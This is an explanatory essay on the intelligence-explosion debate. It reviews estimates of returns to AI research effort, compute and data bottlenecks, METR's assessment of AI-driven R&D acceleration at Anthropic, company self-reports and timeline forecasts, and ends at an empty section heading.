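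In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers. Chan, Winter and colleagues report the central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The 90% credible intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. If the model is right, each interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

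These results favour acceleration, but Ho and Whitfill put little trust in them. Counting the papers in one field misses ideas that came from other fields. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", a design that came largely from research on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate to measure each field's progress, so they had to assume that the rate had been constant.

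Their alternative measure of effort uses OpenAI's own compute and staff from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. If compute is given two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, total effort grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which puts r at roughly 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure has the opposite fault, because it leaves out everything OpenAI learned from other people's research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r. A reasonable change in how to count researchers is enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

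Chan and colleagues also point out a mismatch between the data and the model. The number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently a trained system runs, but the estimates measure how efficiently companies can train one. On the other hand, most estimates leave out gains that come after the main training, such as better fine-tuning and tools. They also don't account for the possibility that one brilliant AI researcher could do what no number of mediocre ones could.

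The growth model may not hold when progress is very fast. Economists have tested it on growth of a few per cent a year, far below what an intelligence explosion would involve. The model puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so with enough researchers it would allow any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

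Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to work out how fast progress could accelerate. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and use the averages across the three fields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

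But the forecast of a tenfold speed-up in about 17 months depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic, though they hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent. If r stays at about 1.4 and λ is 0.7, the speed-up takes about 31 months.

### Compute for experiments

Testing an idea about AI often means training a model, which takes compute. Millions of AI researchers who shared today's computers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

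Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction multiplies compute by labour, with about two-thirds of the weight on compute. If only labour grows, r falls to a third of its estimated value. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and progress fades in all three fields.

This correction assumes that better software does not reduce the compute that experiments need, but Forethought points out that it should. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same computers can train twice as many such models. The number of experiments and the number of AI researchers would then double together, and the original r would apply again.

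But experiments that use less compute help only if researchers can keep learning from models of the same ability. If they need experiments close to the size of the best current model, better algorithms do not help, because they improve that model as much as the experiments. A company with a third as much compute for research as for its main training run would have enough for only a third of one full-size experiment, however good its software became.

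Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, which economists call the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for instance by designing better experiments, and the outcome still depends on whether r > 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps total research effort, and growth accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

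Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As wages rose relative to the price of compute, companies that could easily replace labour with compute should have shifted towards compute. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute directly, they estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. When they measured compute by the number of near-full-size experiments it could support, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

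Neither figure deserves much confidence. The study had 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu's only data on research compute came from one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and they assumed that every company spent the same proportion on research in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, but the second estimate depends on that number. The favourable result is also fragile, since σ fell to 0.89 in one check that calculated compute prices differently.

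Even if compute eventually limits software progress, that progress may speed up a lot first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which labour and compute are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about thirtyfold, but no further. If σ were close to zero, extra researchers would barely speed it up.

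The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments are enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of compute and relatively small ones at low levels. Researchers who tested it only on small models might have missed most of its value. Past estimates of r may also be too high, because compute was growing and kept making new kinds of improvement possible.

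Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment to settle the question. A company could randomly assign research teams different compute budgets and compare how many useful algorithms each team found. Checking whether those algorithms work at the largest scale would cost as much as training a frontier model, so only a few organisations could do this last step.

### Data, remaining human tasks and training time

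AI progress also depends on training data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress past 2028. People may also be unable to write useful examples for systems more capable than they are. Developers have partly got around these limits by letting models attempt problems in mathematics and programming and learn from whether the answers are correct.

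This method suits AI research because an AI agent can change a training program and measure whether the next model learns faster. It suits biology less because a laboratory test may take weeks. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make current systems good at work with no clear way to score the result. An explosion in efficiency could therefore produce systems far better than people at AI research and mathematics but no better than people at some other tasks.

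Tasks that AI cannot do would be bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described, mainly before full automation. For progress to keep accelerating, AI systems would have to keep taking over the remaining tasks. People could help by moving to the tasks AI cannot yet do and leaving the rest to machines.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues modelled software and hardware research together. According to Chan and colleagues, they found that fast enough automation of both could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. The result comes from a model, and nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest. Citing a calibration by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, Chan and colleagues judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion but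 is probably getting close.

Training also takes time. The longest runs can last three months or more, during which the AI researchers cannot use the model they are building. In the example with r = 1.4, the sixth doubling takes three months. If every improvement needed a three-month run, each later model would have to be more than twice as efficient as its predecessor to keep up with the example's pace.

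Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving a finished model with further training or better tools. They can also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. In Forethought's example, a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a stronger system. If each run were somewhat shorter than the last, training time wouldn't necessarily stop progress from accelerating.

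In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord is less optimistic about the end of this process. He thinks there is probably a minimum time for each kind of improvement. AI systems can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while each round of improvement got shorter, settle into fast but steady exponential growth once the rounds reached their minimum length, and finally level off. He recommends that companies report how long their rounds take, because growth rates over a limited period cannot show whether the process is heading for infinity.

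### Chip design and chip production

All of this assumes a fixed stock of computers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes broader explosions that add feedback loops through chip design and chip production, eventually with robots working in the factories.

A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but a new chip design has to be manufactured before anyone can use it. Ord expects that replacing the current technology for printing the finest patterns on chips could take decades.

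Software progress fades when r is below 1 only if the stock of compute is constant. Suppose instead that compute doubles every year through ordinary investment, with no help from AI. In the Jones model with λ = 0.7 and β = 1, where r is 0.7, the growth rate of software efficiency then settles at 2.3 times that of compute. Efficiency doubles about every five months for as long as the investment continues.

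If AI also speeds up the improvement of chips, two weak loops can together produce an explosion. The size of the AI workforce depends on software efficiency multiplied by compute. Suppose that each doubling of research effort brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of chip performance. Neither loop would accelerate by itself, but together they bring 1.1 doublings of the workforce, more than the one needed for progress to accelerate. Historical estimates for hardware are well above 1, so this route looks promising in theory. But the calculation leaves out the time and money needed to manufacture the new chips, which are the main reason to expect the hardware loops to be slower. A software explosion that stalled for lack of compute could start again years later, when new factories opened.

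### How large and fast a software explosion could be

The speed of progress just after full automation depends on how many automated researchers a company can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the number could be about ten times higher or lower.

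The calculation assumes that expert-level AI systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do. Forethought warns that the first ones might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of a human expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though they would need less computation as efficiency improved. Forethought roughly guesses that the extra researchers would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two.

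Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how far the process could go in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assume that after full automation, efficiency could rise by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ (20 to 53 doublings) before reaching effective limits. Software and hardware together have recently raised the effective compute used for training about tenfold a year, so this corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. The range is wide because little is known about the limits, which depend partly on the physics of computing. As efficiency approached them, r would fall below 1 and progress would slow.

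The time it would take depends even more on the assumptions. In the example with r = 1.4 and a first doubling of six months, a millionfold gain takes about three and a half years. Forethought also works through a much faster case, with a first doubling of one month, an r of 3 and no loss from duplicated work. The next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the whole series would be over in less than three months if nothing stopped it. Forethought's best guess for r is lower. It estimates roughly 1 to 4 from the historical data, and reduces this to between 0.5 and 2 with compute held fixed.

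The lower half of that range would still bring rapid change at first. With r at 0.7, a first doubling of one month and no loss from duplicated work, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year, and its growth keeps slowing after that. Forethought estimates very roughly that today's best systems improve by the same amount each year from software, hardware and spending combined. The thirtyfold rise would come when AI systems could already do every part of AI research.

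## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI has probably begun to speed up its own development, at least at one company. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

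METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The data included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and internal staff surveys, according to METR's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also held about fifteen interviews. In return for this access, METR let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public.

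### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from Epoch AI that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is "around twice" as fast, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

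Even a steady rise on this index means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. In a September essay on the blog *Noahpinion*, Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five more points roughly double a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, the time horizon would double about every 4.3 months, and at 1.9 times that pace, every 2.3 months.

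The estimate depends on which models METR counts. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

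The 1.9 figure may be too high for other reasons too. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later progress look like acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public rise came from catching up with its competitors.

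OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points a year. The two indexes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

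### How much of it comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this number is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration and leave open how much came from AI. Their analysis does not flatly contradict METR, because METR ruled out only one input, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and compute for experiments. But it does mean that the 80% figure should not be treated as a measurement.

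Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. METR (2026) had already objected in May to a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing its sample size, its framing and earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

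Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. In Ho and Whitfill's simple correction for compute, labour has about a third of the weight in research effort. If labour became 12 times as productive while compute stayed the same, research effort would rise by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3 times. To double research effort, labour would have to become eight times as productive. This shows only that the two figures are compatible, since people who overestimated their own productivity by half would give a similar result.

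Counts of code can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. Thomas Kwa of METR argued from Anthropic's code output that AI had plausibly more than doubled what its researchers could do, though he noted that others at METR disagreed. One reader replied that their team could test more product ideas now that code took less effort to write, but found good ones about as often as before.

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning on this point, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his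 own and promised that Anthropic would report its own analysis in the following weeks.

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the company's public risk report in August described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Ajeya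 Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Because this share measures only who writes the code, it could reach 100% while people still chose every experiment.

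A second measure is closer to research itself. In September, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude carries the work forward under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so the result depends partly on how the models judged their own role. Naam points out that in Anthropic's graph, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks but completes none autonomously.

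In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not require the system to finish such tasks without help or to succeed most of the time. OpenAI also warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its measures of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

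In a second post, published in November, OpenAI estimated how often its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) succeed without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

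Agents' success rates vary greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a model's training, but in only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. The median researcher's use of agents rose 62% from September to October, to about $2,400 worth of work a day at OpenAI's list prices.

People still supply most of the main ideas. The researchers responsible for the main training run of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. Some of these researchers developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*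 (2026). Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), a safety document, covers the same model. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* set that threshold at help equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to such an engineer plus a 2024 model. The rating therefore describes a very useful assistant, well short of full automation of AI research.

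Google has published less. When Google DeepMind released its Gemini 4 Argon model, it reported how often its AI succeeded on internal tasks of different lengths, but only for a single period. Naam reads the results as showing an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person about nine minutes.

### The case for doubt

Naam thinks figures like Google's undermine forecasts of an imminent intelligence explosion. To do research without people, AI must reliably complete long chains of tasks, so he looks at the length of task on which it succeeds 80% of the time. He estimates that this length is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The usual extrapolation from the ECI gives a length 33 times as long.

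Part of that gap arises because METR bases its task times on a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the project might work up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold adjustment would reduce Naam's gap from 33-fold to about threefold. The result also depends heavily on requiring an 80% success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded almost half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so a 50% standard would give a time horizon of hours rather than minutes.

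Naam published his essay on these charts after METR's report, partly as a reply to it. He says that the cause of the acceleration is unsettled, criticises the redactions and argues that the more detailed data from OpenAI and Google show slow progress towards autonomy. He does not deny that AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Much of this is compatible with METR's conclusion, because Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance. An assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time, but it could not replace the researcher. Naam's evidence therefore counts more against forecasts of full automation in the next few months than against METR's estimate of the current speed-up.

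Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could manage without that correction in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and newer models have since appeared, including the unreleased ones that METR studied. But the test does assess whether an expert would accept the research as good, which most benchmarks don't.

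### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

A company can double its pace with AI and still be far from an intelligence explosion. An explosion depends on whether each improvement helps enough with the next one, which r, the returns to research effort, is meant to capture. In September 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues estimated that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the ECI raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that the actual gain was about 9% and rising.

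The threshold implies that, other things being equal, each point takes about 15% more research than the last. If AI makes research only 9% more productive with each point, the next point takes 5.5% longer (1.15 ÷ 1.09). After 14 points, roughly a year of progress at Epoch's rate, each point would take about twice as long as at the start. If the gain were 20%, each point would take about 4% less time than the one before, and after 14 points, a point would take just over half as long as at the start.

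A 15% gain per index point doubles research productivity every five points, while a 9% gain doubles it about every eight. By Epoch's rule of thumb, the time horizon also doubles with every five-point rise in the index.

The example holds staff and compute constant. In reality, companies keep adding both, so they can speed up even when the feedback from AI is too weak to sustain the acceleration on its own. METR's doubling therefore does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues made their 9% estimate before METR's report came out, and if AI's contribution grew as quickly as METR believes, that estimate may already be too low.

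Naam's estimate from the same month is much less favourable to an explosion. He calculated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to become superhuman in areas with easily checked answers, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, and eventually to improve itself autonomously. But he expects this self-improvement to bring diminishing returns unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

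Cunningham and Naam both think the loop is below the threshold, but they disagree about how far. A few more generations of useful models could bring an increase from 9% to 15%, but a five- or tenfold increase would probably need a different kind of AI. METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, which weighs somewhat against Naam. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

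### Forecasts of full automation

METR's report had its greatest effect on the AI Futures Project, a group that already expected rapid progress. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and an intelligence explosion follows. By the autumn of 2026, the group expected this to happen somewhat later than in the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and named METR's report as the biggest single reason.

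They calculate that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which puts the company five months ahead of the scenario. The 1.7 multiplier follows from METR's figures if 80% of a doubling means 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

The forecasters focus on a "superhuman AI researcher", defined roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

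The group used several methods, and most give a date in 2027. Extrapolating the models' "research taste", their ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 speed-up, gives a median of February 2027, or later if it must also match a slower pace in May.

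These results are not fully independent, because most of the methods use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, and an error in either could affect several results at once. The observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, so either the model or the observation may be wrong, and most of the evidence for the observation is not public. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they invited corrections.

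Forecasters outside this group expect AI that can do nearly all intellectual work to arrive much later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

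| Forecast or goal | Milestone | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a large deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI's goal, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
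| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |

Definitions explain only part of the spread. A superhuman AI researcher has to master only one occupation, so it could arrive well before AGI in the institute's sense. But the second row describes a system at least roughly as capable as the institute's AGI, and the AI Futures Project gives it about an even chance of arriving more than twenty years before the experts' median. The main disagreement is about what happens after AI can do AI research. If that sets off an intelligence explosion, AI could master the other occupations within months.

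Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would move from assisting developers to doing development itself, but disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies.

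Both the interviews and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey took place before METR's report. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. That is a reason to expect earlier dates than 2050, though Naam considers good benchmark results a poor guide to real research.

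## How much faster could science and industry go?

A company with AI systems as good as human researchers could set some of them to work on batteries, vaccines or mathematics instead of the next AI model. How much faster those fields would advance depends on how much of their work is thinking and how much is waiting for physical processes.

### Automated science

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) to AI that could do essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. He said in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* that this might be one system or many.

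Karnofsky argues that human minds are the scarce input to growth. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, and better ideas made it possible to feed more people, so growth sped up. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company could add AI researchers by buying more computers. In his *Most Important Century* series on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that this could make the twenty-first century the most important ever for humanity.

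In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky later asked what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of the work. If the remaining 1% takes up 1% of a project's time, research could still go up to 100 times faster. But that 1% of tasks might take up half the time, in which case research could at most double in speed.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates how much faster research effort could grow with AI. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. Training compute for the largest AI models has been growing 4.5-fold a year and training efficiency about threefold, a combined increase of more than tenfold. The paper assumes that this lets a company run ten times as many copies of a model of a given ability on the same hardware. Since the hardware for running models also grows about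 2.5-fold a year, the AI workforce would grow 25-fold a year.

A footnote in the paper implies a weaker link between training and running costs, which would reduce the figure of 25 to about 8. The paper also cites a 500-fold fall in the price of one level of ability in under three years, which supports the higher figure.

By one estimate, AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort, at 2,400% a year compared with 4%. The gap is smaller when measured in doublings. AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as often.

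MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Jones growth equation to estimate how much progress research effort produces, with A now standing for technology in general. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, based on American data from 1930 to 2015. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. After a century, technology is about 3.5 times as productive.

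To fit that century into ten years, progress would have to be ten times as fast. Because researchers duplicate each other's work, their number would have to jump immediately by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Ideas would also get harder to find ten times as fast, so the workforce would then have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, or another 29-fold over the decade. In total, research effort would have to rise about 620-fold.

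Their conservative scenario greatly exceeds this. It assumes that the largest training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not set off a software explosion. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (A later passage in the paper says ten billion-fold, but the factors in its table multiply to ten million.) They calculate that this growth would bring more than 300 years of progress. In their aggressive scenario, effort grows a hundred trillion-fold.

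With these values, the returns to research effort, r, are only about 0.3 for technology as a whole, so better technology in general would not sustain the acceleration. For the acceleration to continue, the AI workforce would have to keep growing through better AI and more chips.

Research also needs laboratories, so MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking 70% of the weight in research effort and physical inputs 30%. With those weights, a ten-million-fold increase in thinking still produces about 170 years of progress in the decade, even if physical inputs stay fixed. This estimate is generous because it assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment.

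In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. The ten-million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. The average is about 7 times as fast, which gives around 70 years of progress in the decade, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that their case "no longer seems clear" in this model, though they still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

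The century of progress in the forecast is an average over all fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could be enough to reach it even if medicine stood still. A reader who imagines a hundred years of new drugs may therefore expect more than the forecast implies.

### What thinking cannot speed up

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei considers medicine directly. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and trained in biology, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon.

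He thinks five things limit those returns. The outside world moves at its own speed, and cells take days to grow however clever the biologist is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, and a superhuman mind could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone restrict what researchers can do. Finally, no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics.

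Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and ten six-month experiments done one after another. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half years. Infinitely fast thinking would only bring it down to five, so researchers would have to change the experiments to go any faster.

| Change, added to those above it | Rounds of experiment in sequence | Length of each round | Whole project | Speed-up |
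| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None: people do the thinking | 10 | 6 months | 10 years | – |
| Thinking takes no time | 10 | 6 months | 5 years | 2 times |
| Parallel trials fit the ten experiments into four rounds | 4 | 6 months | 2 years | 5 times |
| Simulation replaces two of the rounds | 2 | 6 months | 1 year | 10 times |
| Better measurements give an answer in half the time | 2 | 3 months | 6 months | 20 times |

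Running trials in parallel takes more laboratory space, and some of them will test ideas that an earlier result would have ruled out. A simulation helps only if it is accurate, and making it accurate usually takes data from earlier experiments. A trial of an anti-ageing drug may take years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the drug's effect. The minimum time is the number of rounds of experiments that have to come one after another, multiplied by the length of each round.

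This minimum applies to each project separately. A thousand projects can run at the same time, so a field could make a great deal of progress in a year even if each treatment took at least a year to develop.

Amodei estimates a tenfold speed-up for biology, or 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He suggests that talent limits the rate of these discoveries more than experiments do, since a small number of people make them, often repeatedly, and many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have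 to work the first time.

He attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, since researchers need large studies to detect a small benefit. He argues that effective treatments move faster, citing the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. Faster thinking would have saved little of that time, because Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, and almost all the remaining time went on testing, manufacturing and approval.

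Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because human failings, institutions and laws restrict research more than he thinks. Chollet, quoted in Noahpinion, doubts the value of extra intelligence itself. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since each improvement eventually makes little difference. The 25-year delay over CRISPR suggests that human scientists are still some way from that point.

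### What AI has contributed to science

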